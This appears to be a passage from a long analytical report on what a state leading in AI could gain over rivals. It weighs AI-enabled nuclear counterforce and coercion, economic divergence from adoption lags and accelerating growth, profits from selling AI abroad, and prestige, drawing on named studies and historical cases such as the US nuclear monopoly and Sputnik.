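As Lin points out, the result about computing time holds only for the worst case. Ordinary battlefield problems may be much easier to solve, and a computer can often find a nearly correct answer quickly when it can't find the exact one. A nearly correct answer is good enough for many battles, but not for an attacker who has to find every submarine.

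How often the worst case would arise is less clear. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist expects states to use AI to deceive each other's sensors with "fog-of-war machines" (reviewed in Karadeniz 2025). A rival that deploys decoys is trying to make the attacker's problem hard, so the average case is a poor guide. But decoys wouldn't necessarily make the problem mathematically impossible. Geist's argument gives good reason to expect the task to stay difficult, and weaker reason to think no AI could ever do it.

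### The case that AI could do it

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed recent argument on the other side. His article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) claims that cost has kept disarming strikes out of reach, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

He reasons from the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a state that relies on a missile shield runs out of money first. But if AI takes over most of the design, testing and paperwork in the leader's aerospace industry and cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile, stopping missiles becomes cheaper than building them. The leader could also afford fleets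 of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and so make the leader more willing to consider a strike.

Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that the leader would do best to strike without warning in peacetime. Mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and most submarines are in port, so the attacker has to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from close to the rival's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while its government would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a reply. The interceptors would shoot down any surviving missiles that the rival launched. Pimpale estimates that a state could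 build these capabilities within two to five years of gaining a large enough AI lead.

The article supports its claim of a tenfold fall in costs with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on sales and administration, and 31 to 51 per cent on production. If AI did all the research, sales and administration for free, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks component prices could fall a long way too, since a satellite's orientation sensor can cost over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He may be right, but the accounts alone support a much smaller saving.

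Comparing interceptors with missiles also leaves out decoys. Suppose each $1 million missile releases ten $10,000 decoys that the leader can't tell from warheads. The rival then spends $1.1 million on each missile it fires back, decoys included, and the leader has to fire eleven interceptors, which also cost $1.1 million at Pimpale's assumed price of $100,000 each. The leader's cost advantage is gone even if every interceptor hits.

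### What the dispute turns on

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they went through the same steps as Pimpale and described obstacles for the attacker at each one. Seawater blocks nearly all radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack fails if it misses one submarine. The United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

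Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A lagging state can hang netting over roads, drive its launchers faster, build dummy launchers or play recordings of submarines underwater, even if its AI is worse than the leader's.

The two sides disagree mainly about speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast other states adapt, and he accepts that a gap between the two could create dangerous periods. Pimpale expects the leader to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) gives him some support by warning that states generally take very long to modify their strategic defences. New submarines take years to build, but decoys and tunnels take much less time, and Pimpale himself says defenders can put them in place relatively quickly.

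Whether the rival notices in time depends on what the leader is building. The rival would see thousands of interceptors in orbit and could start to respond long before they were ready. It might see no sign of an improvement in the software that interprets pictures the leader already collects. A sudden breakthrough in such software is probably the worst case for deterrence, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy say governments should take the possibility of a very rapid jump in AI seriously even if they think it unlikely.

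They also describe an old disagreement about how much damage a state would accept. Most academic theorists hold that the attacker has lost if even a tenth of a large arsenal gets through. American policy has long assumed that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. In the formula, with B at 1,000 and C at 10, halving the damage from retaliation from 5,000 to 2,500 lowers the break-even chance only from 0.84 to 0.72. Cutting it by nine tenths, to 500, lowers the chance to 0.34. An AI lead that reduced the damage without preventing it would therefore have to reduce it very deeply before a strike became tempting.

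The gains from coercion might also be smaller than they appear. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that even a leader able to dominate China might lose more than it gained by trying, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own rapid growth and reduce its trade. He also thinks that an attack on a large arsenal would probably miss some weapons, leaving potentially dozens of warheads for retaliation.

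For the United States, Russia and China, the case that retaliation will survive looks stronger. Pimpale's plan needs the leader to stay ahead in several contests at once, for years, against a rival with strong reasons to respond. A surprise attack in peacetime also becomes much harder if the rival keeps more submarines at sea and sends its launchers out on patrol. Retaliation is less certain to survive if AI advances very quickly, or if the state has a small arsenal. Britain relies entirely on submarines and usually has only one on patrol. A leader with a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking one submarine would be above the 0.84 threshold, provided it could also destroy those in port.

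Protecting the ability to retaliate creates its own risks. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing its communications may let junior officers launch on their own authority. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less confident states are that their weapons would survive a first strike, the greater the risks they will take with AI in their nuclear systems. Mueller argued that stability depends on what governments believe, so a state might take all these risks to guard against a capability that nobody has.

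### What nuclear advantages have bought

No state is yet known to have used a large AI lead to coerce a rival. The nearest historical comparison is nuclear weapons, which also gave some states a sudden ability to hurt others.

The United States was the only nuclear power from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal and supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. The monopoly may have discouraged him from shooting down the supply planes, but it did not make him leave Eastern Europe.

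Winter-Levy attributes American restraint partly to ethics and politics, since American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and didn't want to start another war. The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. So the prize was large, but p was doubtful and F was high. An AI leader might have better odds. It might also have more usable weapons, since a government that would never drop an atomic bomb might switch off a port for a day. The monopoly is a single case with nothing to compare it to, but it is good evidence that a state can be the only one with a devastating weapon for years and still get few concessions from its main rival.

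*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines 210 compellent threats made from 1918 to 2001. A compellent threat demands that the target change something, for example by withdrawing from territory, whereas a deterrent threat tells it not to act. Nuclear states got what they demanded about 20 per cent of the time and other states about 32 per cent. After accounting for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made compellent threats more likely to succeed. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and because using them to win a limited concession would do the user too much harm for the threat to be believable.

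States choose when to make threats, which complicates the comparison. A nuclear state might make bolder demands, or its target might give way before any threat is on record. For AI, the finding applies best to threats of mass destruction, such as a threat to release an engineered disease. Cyberattacks are cheaper to carry out and can do limited damage, so a threat to use them might be easier to believe. But Winter-Levy describes the record of using sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns to coerce nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed", and thinks that is generous.

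Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, also published in 2013. He studied crises between nuclear-armed states and counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, for a total of 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its aims in 54 per cent of its cases and the side with fewer in 15 per cent. Kroenig argues that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one, so its opponent backs down first.

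Sechser and Fuhrmann counted threats by all kinds of states against all kinds of targets, while Kroenig counted which side came out ahead when two nuclear powers confronted each other. Kroenig's sample is small, and the American side, which usually had more warheads, often had other advantages too. But if he is right, an AI lead could win concessions without making a disarming strike possible. Somewhat better missile defences or submarine tracking would lower the leader's expected losses, and the rival would know it. An analyst who trusts Kroenig's result should therefore use a lower F even when the rival's weapons are sure to survive. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, the same lead would add little to p.

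Fearon sides with the sceptics, and his main example is North Korea. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, but the United States has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the state that cares most has a good chance of winning. That suggests letting F vary with the demand. A rival would run a high risk of nuclear war to keep its government in power and a much lower risk over fishing rights. On Fearon's account, AI-improved forces could help a state take marginal territory even from a nuclear power.

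### Rivals without nuclear weapons

Most states have no nuclear weapons, and for them F is closer to 40 than to 5,000. If the prize is 1,000, the leader needs only a 5 per cent chance of success.

Recent events suggest how exposed states without nuclear weapons are. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Neither country could threaten nuclear retaliation. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He expects that the first armies to use advanced AI well will have similar opportunities against opponents without nuclear weapons.

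Such a state can also change the leader's calculation by imposing heavy losses whether or not the attempt succeeds. If resistance to an occupation raised C from 10 to 500, the break-even chance would rise from 0.05 to about 0.52. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban, but it lost both wars after years of fighting. Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defenders on the battlefield, since attackers have to cross open ground under much better surveillance. This kind of resistance does little against a blackout or a forged broadcast, because the leader doesn't need to send troops.

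A small state may also have little that the leader wants. If all it could concede were worth 50 to the leader, the break-even chance would be 0.56 even with F at 40 and C at 10. This gives such a state some protection, but it doesn't help one with a strategic strait or the world's best chip factories.

Allies can raise F. If the leader believed there was a 10 per cent chance that the state's protector would answer with nuclear weapons, the expected cost of failure would be 540. The break-even chance for a prize of 1,000 would return to about 0.36, and imperfect defences could again be enough. But a protector's promise deters only states other than the protector. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States to deter China and North Korea. If the United States is the AI leader, its nuclear weapons do not protect them from American pressure, so they have to rely on their own defences and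 on what Washington would lose by alienating them.

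## Estimating economic gains that defence does not touch

Even if a rival's defences denied the leader every coercive payoff, the rival could still end up much poorer. AI can widen the gap without any hostile act if the rival adopts the technology later, or if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, so that the larger one pulls away. In both cases the size of the gap depends mainly on how fast AI makes economies grow, and economists disagree enormously about that.

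### The cost of being late

Let both economies follow the same path, with output growing at a continuous rate g, and let the rival trail by L years. If the leader produces Y0e^(gt) in year t, the rival produces what the leader did L years earlier, Y0e^(g(t − L)). Dividing the first amount by the second gives the ratio of their outputs:

e^(gL)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In an invented case with growth g of 3 per cent a year and a lag L of four months, the leader produces only 1.01 times as much as the rival. With 30 per cent growth and a lag of one year the ratio is 1.35, and with 50 per cent and three years it is 4.5. A lag that matters little at today's growth rates could therefore matter a great deal if growth rose sharply. The ratio stays constant as long as g and L do.

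Countries differ in wealth for reasons besides AI, so if only the AI arrives late, g should be the extra growth that AI brings, and any older gap stays as it was. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), a note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculates this for poor countries. In its central scenario, AI raises growth in the richest economies from 2 to 18 per cent a year over 15 years, and poor countries get the same 16-percentage-point boost ten years later. By year 25 their incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, since e^(0.16 × 10) is 4.95. After that the gap stops widening, but nothing in the model closes it. If the boost faded, poor countries would eventually catch up.

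The lag in this model comes from costs. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machines get cheaper everywhere, but in a poor country they cost more to finance and run, and the workers they would replace earn less, so the switch comes later. If machine costs halve every h years, then

L = h × log₂(cost disadvantage)

where the cost disadvantage compares the price of machines relative to labour in the two countries. A tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time give a lag of about ten years. A closer rival might face only a twofold disadvantage, which would put it three years behind.

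If machine costs halved every year instead, the same twofold disadvantage would mean a lag of only one year. Faster progress in AI raises g but also shortens L, so the two effects partly offset each other. Latham-Proença warns that a very fast takeoff fits poorly with a long lag. An analyst should be wary of cases like 50 per cent growth with a three-year lag, which multiply a high guess for g by a high guess for L.

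### When growth itself speeds up

Tom Davidson examines a more dramatic possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. In recent history growth has been roughly exponential, and two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output that could be used to build still more. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew.

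In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy of size Y grows at the rate kY. Solving that equation gives

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the starting output and k measures how strongly size feeds growth. Take a leader with an output of 60, a rival with 40, and k = 0.0005, all invented numbers. The leader starts out growing at 3 per cent a year and the rival at 2 per cent.

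| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

The leader's share of output changes little for twenty years, then rises to nearly all of it in little more than a decade. Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite a few months after year 33, so something would have to slow its growth before then. Davidson thinks it plausible that at the limits of technology both thinking work and physical infrastructure could double within weeks. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

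This is the fixed lag again, with a g that keeps rising. The rival takes 16 years and eight months to grow from 40 to 60, then follows the leader's path exactly, with that delay. A much shorter lag has a similar effect if growth gets fast enough. A rival one year behind on the same curve would produce 97 per cent as much as the leader at the start, 77 per cent in year 30 and 25 per cent in year 33.

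### Davidson's objections to his own argument

Countries that trade freely grow together, at a rate that depends on the size of their whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it left the bloc, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A leader that wants to outgrow the rest of the world therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its partners.

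Davidson thinks the leader could get there. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (A quarter share cannot grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half. A leader that only wants to outgrow one rival needs less, because its bloc only has to be bigger than the rival's. In the invented case, the rival could outgrow the leader by forming a bloc with countries that produce another 30, since a bloc producing 70 grows faster than one producing 60.

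No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries, and a leader that stopped trading would have to replace those suppliers. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards and could go on to outgrow everyone else. If its economy doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms of trade, or withdraw from trade gradually.

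Davidson presents this as a way to get ahead without aggression, but a sudden break in trade would hurt a rival that relied on the leader's exports. Any gain from that damage, or from threatening it, would be coercive.

Davidson is fairly convinced by one objection, that copying is easier than inventing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. OpenAI announced its model o1 with a graph relating performance to computing power, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can train their own models on the output of a model the leader sells, and take apart any robot the leader exports.

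The last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent for splitting the bloc. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy band together and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this worry would hold back a country acting alone, whose government can stop part of the economy from breaking away, or a bloc held together by a shared ideology.

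Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, and accept a smaller economy in the short run for a larger share later. He thinks the United States and its allies might do this to authoritarian countries, or China and its partners might do it to the US-led bloc. A small group that had seized power might also try. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent it.

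### Putting a number on copying

For an estimate, the spread of technology can be a quantity like any other. Let s be the part of the leader's growth advantage that the rival makes up by copying. If size alone would let the leader grow at 30 per cent and the rival at 10, and s is one half, the rival grows at 20. With s at zero this is Davidson's model, and with s at one both economies grow at the same rate. If r is the ratio of the leader's output to the rival's at the start, the ratio at a later date is

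1 + (r − 1)(Y/Y0)^(1 − s)

where Y/Y0 is how many times larger the leader's economy has become. The table uses the same invented economies of 60 and 40.

| Part of the advantage the rival copies | Leader's share in year 20 | Year 30 | Year 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 86% | 98% |
| Half | 64% | 72% | 86% |
| Nine tenths | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A rival that copies half of the advantage still falls far behind, though it takes longer. It has to copy nearly all of the advantage to keep the shares roughly where they started.

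Nobody knows what s would be in an economy with AGI, and Davidson names this as his greatest uncertainty. It may not be constant, because engineers need time to take a product apart and more time to build a factory that makes it. A six-month delay hardly matters when the leader grows at 3 per cent a year, but at 300 per cent the copy is out of date before it reaches the market. But a rival with good AI could also copy faster.

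### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. An economy that could use all of the sun's energy might grow by a factor of a billion, unless a shortage of materials stopped it. Davidson asks whether a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by reaching these resources first.

A leader with 60 per cent of the world's output might claim only 60 per cent of the resources in space, which would leave its share unchanged. To increase its share, it would need a first-mover advantage that grew as it expanded. Davidson considers such an advantage plausible but doesn't try to settle the question. He is more confident that space could make a lead last. Once a leader reaches the limits of technology, others catch up, but a country that had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead would still have them.

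Davidson gives no date or cost for any of this, so an estimate covering the next ten or twenty years should set the gain from space at zero. An analyst who thinks very fast growth is plausible should add that gain as a separate item, because it could make a lead of a few years permanent.

### How much growth to expect

These formulas need a growth rate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, compares nine forecasts. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. Over the same period, Goldman Sachs expects a rise of 7 per cent for the world, and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, in a Bank for International Settlements working paper, expect 20 to 45 per cent for the United States. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that if machines could do every human task,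 output would grow by 45 per cent a year.

The Council argues that the lowest forecasts already look wrong, because spending on AI raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence, since building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre never makes anyone more productive. The Council itself notes that the figure leaves out productivity gains, which are what Acemoglu forecasts.

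In the RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) ran 1,000 simulations of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. Each one compared a world where AI only assists people with a world where AI agents can replace workers and researchers. Growth averaged 1.8 per cent a year without AI, 2.0 per cent with AI as a tool and 5.8 per cent with agents. By 2045 the economy with agents was on average about 3.6 times as large as the one with tools, but a few extreme runs pull that average up. At the median growth rates, 4.6 per cent with agents and 2.0 per cent with tools, it would be about 1.7 times as large.

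The simulations behind the 3.6 ratio cover a single economy with no trade, copying or competitor, and they assume that the agents do what people want. At most, the ratio measures the leader's advantage over a rival that never gets AI agents. For a rival that gets them a year late, a different calculation by Sytsma is more useful. In the median simulation, moving the takeoff forward by a year is worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP, counting gains up to 2045 and discounting later ones at 8 per cent a year. A rival that started a year late would lose roughly that much. The value is 20 per cent of GDP or less in 5 per cent of runs, and 380 per cent or more in another 5 per cent.

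The next table uses some of these forecasts to calculate gaps between the leader and the rival. It counts only the growth that each forecaster attributes to AI, and it assumes that the rival gets all of that growth, either one or three years late. The forecasters did not publish these gaps.

| Forecast | Does AI replace people? | Leader's advantage, one-year lag | Three-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
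| Acemoglu, high end | In a few tasks | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | In part | 0.7% | 2% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, high end | In part, in every sector | 4% | 12% |
| Sytsma, average with agents | Fully, but agents may be few or inefficient | 4% | 12% |
| Latham-Proença, central scenario | In every task | 17% | 62% |
| Hanson | In every task | 42% | 187% |

If people still do much of the work, a rival one year behind loses at most a few per cent. The large gaps all come from scenarios where machines can do nearly everything. Human labour then no longer limits growth, because an economy can build more machines without needing more workers.

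The figures in the last rows are also less reliable than they look. Latham-Proença took the 18 per cent growth rate from a numerical example by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and says it is not an estimate. In that example the economy ends up investing 56 per cent of its output, whereas Sytsma's simulations assume 20 to 30 per cent. Growth in the Latham-Proença model peaks at 12.1 per cent if machines take over only three quarters of the tasks people do now, and at 7.7 per cent if they take over half. A one-year lag is then worth 11 or 6 per cent, respectively, instead of 17.

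AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the gap between forecasts to three questions. The first is whether AI can learn tasks in which success is hard to measure, such as teaching a class or diagnosing a cough. Acemoglu thinks it mostly can't and that AI will affect only about 5 per cent of output. Korinek thinks tasks differ in difficulty by degrees and AI will gradually learn harder ones. The second question is whether rules on licensing and liability will keep firms from using AI that works. The third is whether AI can do research. If it can, the number of researchers would depend on computer chips instead of population.

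In May 2026 the article concluded that the data so far favoured the sceptics, since patents per researcher, for example, had not visibly risen. But the high forecasts are mostly about later years. In Sytsma's simulations, growth barely improved when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, and it took off only when they made up 90 per cent or more. An economy on its way to very fast growth might therefore look for years much like the one Acemoglu expects.

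Even modest forecasts allow for a noticeable gap if one country uses AI much more than another. The OECD estimates, as reported by the blog Conversable Economist, that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the main advanced economies if firms adopted it slowly, and up to 1.3 points if they adopted it quickly and AI became more capable. Growth in a leader at the top of that range and a rival at the bottom would differ by about one point a year. After ten years the leader's economy would be some 10 per cent larger, relative to the rival's, than if both had adopted AI at the same pace. That is a larger gain than a one-year lag gives even in Aldasoro's highest case.

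### How late rivals are in using AI

The L in the formula is the delay before AI changes what an economy produces. It can be much longer than the delay before a rival matches the leader's model. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

The best historical evidence comes from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. From their figures, Latham-Proença estimates that slow countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. For AI, Latham-Proença adds a few years because machines and factories spread more slowly than phones, and estimates a lag of ten years, though 15 or 20 is also considered plausible.

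Comin and Mestieri also found that these delays have shrunk over two centuries, while the difference in how heavily countries use a technology has grown. On average, non-Western countries use a given technology 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the growth in income gaps since the mid-1800s to this difference in use.

A lasting difference in AI use makes the leader's economic advantage grow each year, while a delay in adoption leaves it at a fixed percentage. If AI adds 8 points to the leader's annual growth and the rival gets the same boost one year later, the leader ends up 8 per cent ahead and stays there. But if the rival uses AI half as intensively and gains only 4 points a year, the leader is 49 per cent ahead after ten years and 123 per cent ahead after twenty. Over a long period, an analyst who has to choose should therefore worry more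 about whether the rival's firms use AI as much as the leader's do than about when they start.

Current data on AI use are mixed. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of global generative AI use in 2024, while middle-income countries accounted for half, more than their share of the world economy. Israel and Singapore used Anthropic's Claude more per person than any other country. The blog Conversable Economist describes surveys by Alexander Bick and colleagues in which American workers were more likely than Europeans to use AI, and American users spent more of their working time on it than European users did. Use was also higher in firms and countries with better personnel management.

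American firms have also been slow to adopt AI. Only about 10 per cent of them used it to produce goods or services in September 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey that the Council cites, although some 40 per cent of workers used generative AI at work.

None of these surveys measures the lag between the United States and China, and Latham-Proença puts both countries at the frontier. The sign of L may differ between industries. China leads in industrial robots, so it might be ahead in factories and behind in offices. An analyst could reasonably try values for L from minus one to three years.

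### Who keeps the money

The estimates so far compare what countries produce. A leader could also profit from selling AI abroad, and its profit would depend on how it and the buyer split the gain.

Davidson gives the example of American AI that shows workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place abroad, even if the United States is well ahead in AI. A single American company selling the AI could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain, but if several companies competed, German firms might keep most of it.

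Suppose, to use invented figures, that the AI is worth 100 to a foreign factory and costs 10 to supply. The price determines how the factory and the supplier split the gain of 90.

| Price of the AI | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Change in the leader's lead if the buyer is in a third country | Change if the buyer is in the rival's economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (monopoly) | 80 | 10 | +80 | +70 |
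| 15 (competition) | 5 | 85 | +5 | −80 |

The lead here is the leader's income minus the rival's. When the leader's firms compete for customers in the rival's economy, the rival can gain more from the leader's AI than the leader does. The leader's citizens still benefit from cheap AI at home, but those benefits belong in the estimates of domestic growth.

National income measures the leader's gain better than GDP does. If an American company owns a factory in Germany, the factory's output counts towards German GDP, but the profits sent home count towards American national income. Davidson wonders whether American firms could eventually buy most of the world's factories, in which case American income could grow much faster than American output.

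Falling prices suggest that users have kept a good part of the gain so far. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, and as much as 900-fold for some tasks. Better chips and smaller models account for much of that, but a company without competitors would have had less reason to pass the savings on. Many users are abroad, as only 19 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic comes from the United States. A leader that counted on profits from foreign users would be assuming that competition among AI companies will weaken.

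In the extreme case, one company might keep nearly all the gains. Davidson calculates how a company with a monopoly on advanced AI could come to own more physical capital than the rest of the world combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson thinks this outcome is unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and expects each doubling to take about a year right after AGI arrives. If it happened, the leading country would have the world's richest company, but its government and citizens would gain only through taxes, wages and dividends.

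## Estimating gains in knowledge and prestige

A country ahead in AI may also make discoveries before anyone else and win admiration for them. These gains are harder to estimate than growth. Other countries also get much of the benefit of a discovery, so an analyst has to work out what the leader keeps.

### What the leader keeps of a discovery

Anyone who reads a published proof can use it without using it up, so a published discovery is mostly a shared payoff. The leader gets a positional gain only while the rival can't use the result or has to pay for it, which happens if the leader keeps the result secret, patents it, or applies it sooner than the rival can.

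Suppose a new way of making batteries is worth 10 a year to each country that uses it. The table gives the leader's total benefit minus the rival's in three invented cases.

| What the leader does | What the rival does | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method | Needs a year to build suitable factories | 10 |
| Keeps it secret | Has a one in four chance of finding it each year, so takes four years on average | 40 |
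| Patents it for 20 years | Uses it from the start and pays the leader 3 a year | 120 |

After publication both countries go on gaining 10 a year for as long as the method is useful, so the shared payoff soon far exceeds the leader's 10. The patent brings in money only if the rival's courts enforce it, so it may be worth less than its long life suggests. The inventor also has to publish how the method works, which helps the rival's engineers look for an alternative. A secret is worth less if many laboratories are working on the same problem. If the rival had a one in two chance of finding the method each year, the advantage would fall to 20.

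Most of these gains already appear in the estimates of the leader's growth and its profits from abroad. The rest are mainly credit for discoveries and any knowledge that a government wants for reasons other than money.

A developer can keep one part of an AI result and share another. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it worried that people would use the model for cyberattacks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), Anthropic gave a preview to a group of organisations so that they could improve their cyber defences, and it meant to share the lessons widely. Anthropic kept the model, and the chosen organisations got a head start in finding their own weak points. But if one of them helped to repair a flaw in software that hospitals in Shanghai also run, those hospitals would be safer too.

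Google DeepMind had made similar choices with AlphaFold, its AI system for predicting protein shapes. It published the code in 2021 and later put predictions for over 200 million proteins in a free database, which Chinese laboratories can use as easily as American ones. When it described a stronger version in May 2024, it held back the code for six months and then released it only for non-commercial use. Meanwhile, its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the system to design drugs. Britain and the United States also shared the credit for AlphaFold. Demis Hassabis, who is British, and John Jumper, who is American, shared a Nobel Prize for it, and their London laboratory belongs to an American company.

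Paper and patent counts are a poor measure of which gains a country can keep for itself. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that China received nearly 70 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024–2025, and that by 2022 it was publishing more in leading scientific journals than the United States or the European Union. The papers are open to everyone, so China's lead in them brings mostly prestige. The patents could bring exclusive income, but the Council warns that volume isn't the same as impact. A country can also lead in research without leading in use. The United States came only twenty-fourth in a Microsoft ranking of countries by the share of people who used generative AI in late 2025.

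### Rank and the clubs below it

Political scientists who study prestige mostly write about status. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, in *Status in World Politics*, define it as collective beliefs about a state's ranking on attributes that people value, such as wealth, military power or culture. Rank is zero-sum, because one country can move into first place only if another moves down. A rival's defences can't stop it from losing rank, since hardening its power grid doesn't give it a better AI model. The leader also doesn't need to frighten other states, because they show respect for status voluntarily.

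Status also comes from belonging to a club, and this kind of status is not strictly zero-sum. Several states can be great powers at once, although membership would confer no status if every state had it. A country with the second-best AI might still count as an AI superpower. Suppose a government values being an AI superpower at 6 and being first at another 4. If it slips to second but remains a superpower, it loses 4 of the 10.

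A rival can also limit the leader's prestige by overtaking it, refusing to be impressed, or trying to change what people admire. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, argues that the qualities that earn status can change and that green energy may become a new field of competition for it. A state that was behind in AI but ahead in solar power would have an obvious interest in such a change.

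### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, an 84-kilogram metal ball with a radio transmitter inside. It could not hurt anyone, and no American defence would have changed who launched first. President Eisenhower said it didn't add to his worries about security, but his staff reported that month that American prestige had suffered badly abroad and that more people now believed Soviet claims to scientific superiority.

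The first American attempt to match Sputnik blew up on the launch pad in December 1957. An American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958, and later that year Congress created NASA and voted money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. When the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his vice-president to find a space project that the United States could win. The result was the Apollo programme, which cost about $25 billion and landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969.

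The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a nuclear warhead, so some of the alarm was fear of attack. Apollo is better evidence that prestige matters to governments, because landing on the Moon didn't protect the United States from attack. Sputnik also shows how a gain in prestige can shrink. The Soviet Union was alone in orbit for less than four months, and its success pushed the United States into an effort that overtook it.

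### What governments say about leading in AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the United States must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The Council of Economic Advisers named its 2026 report on AI after the Great Divergence, the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest.

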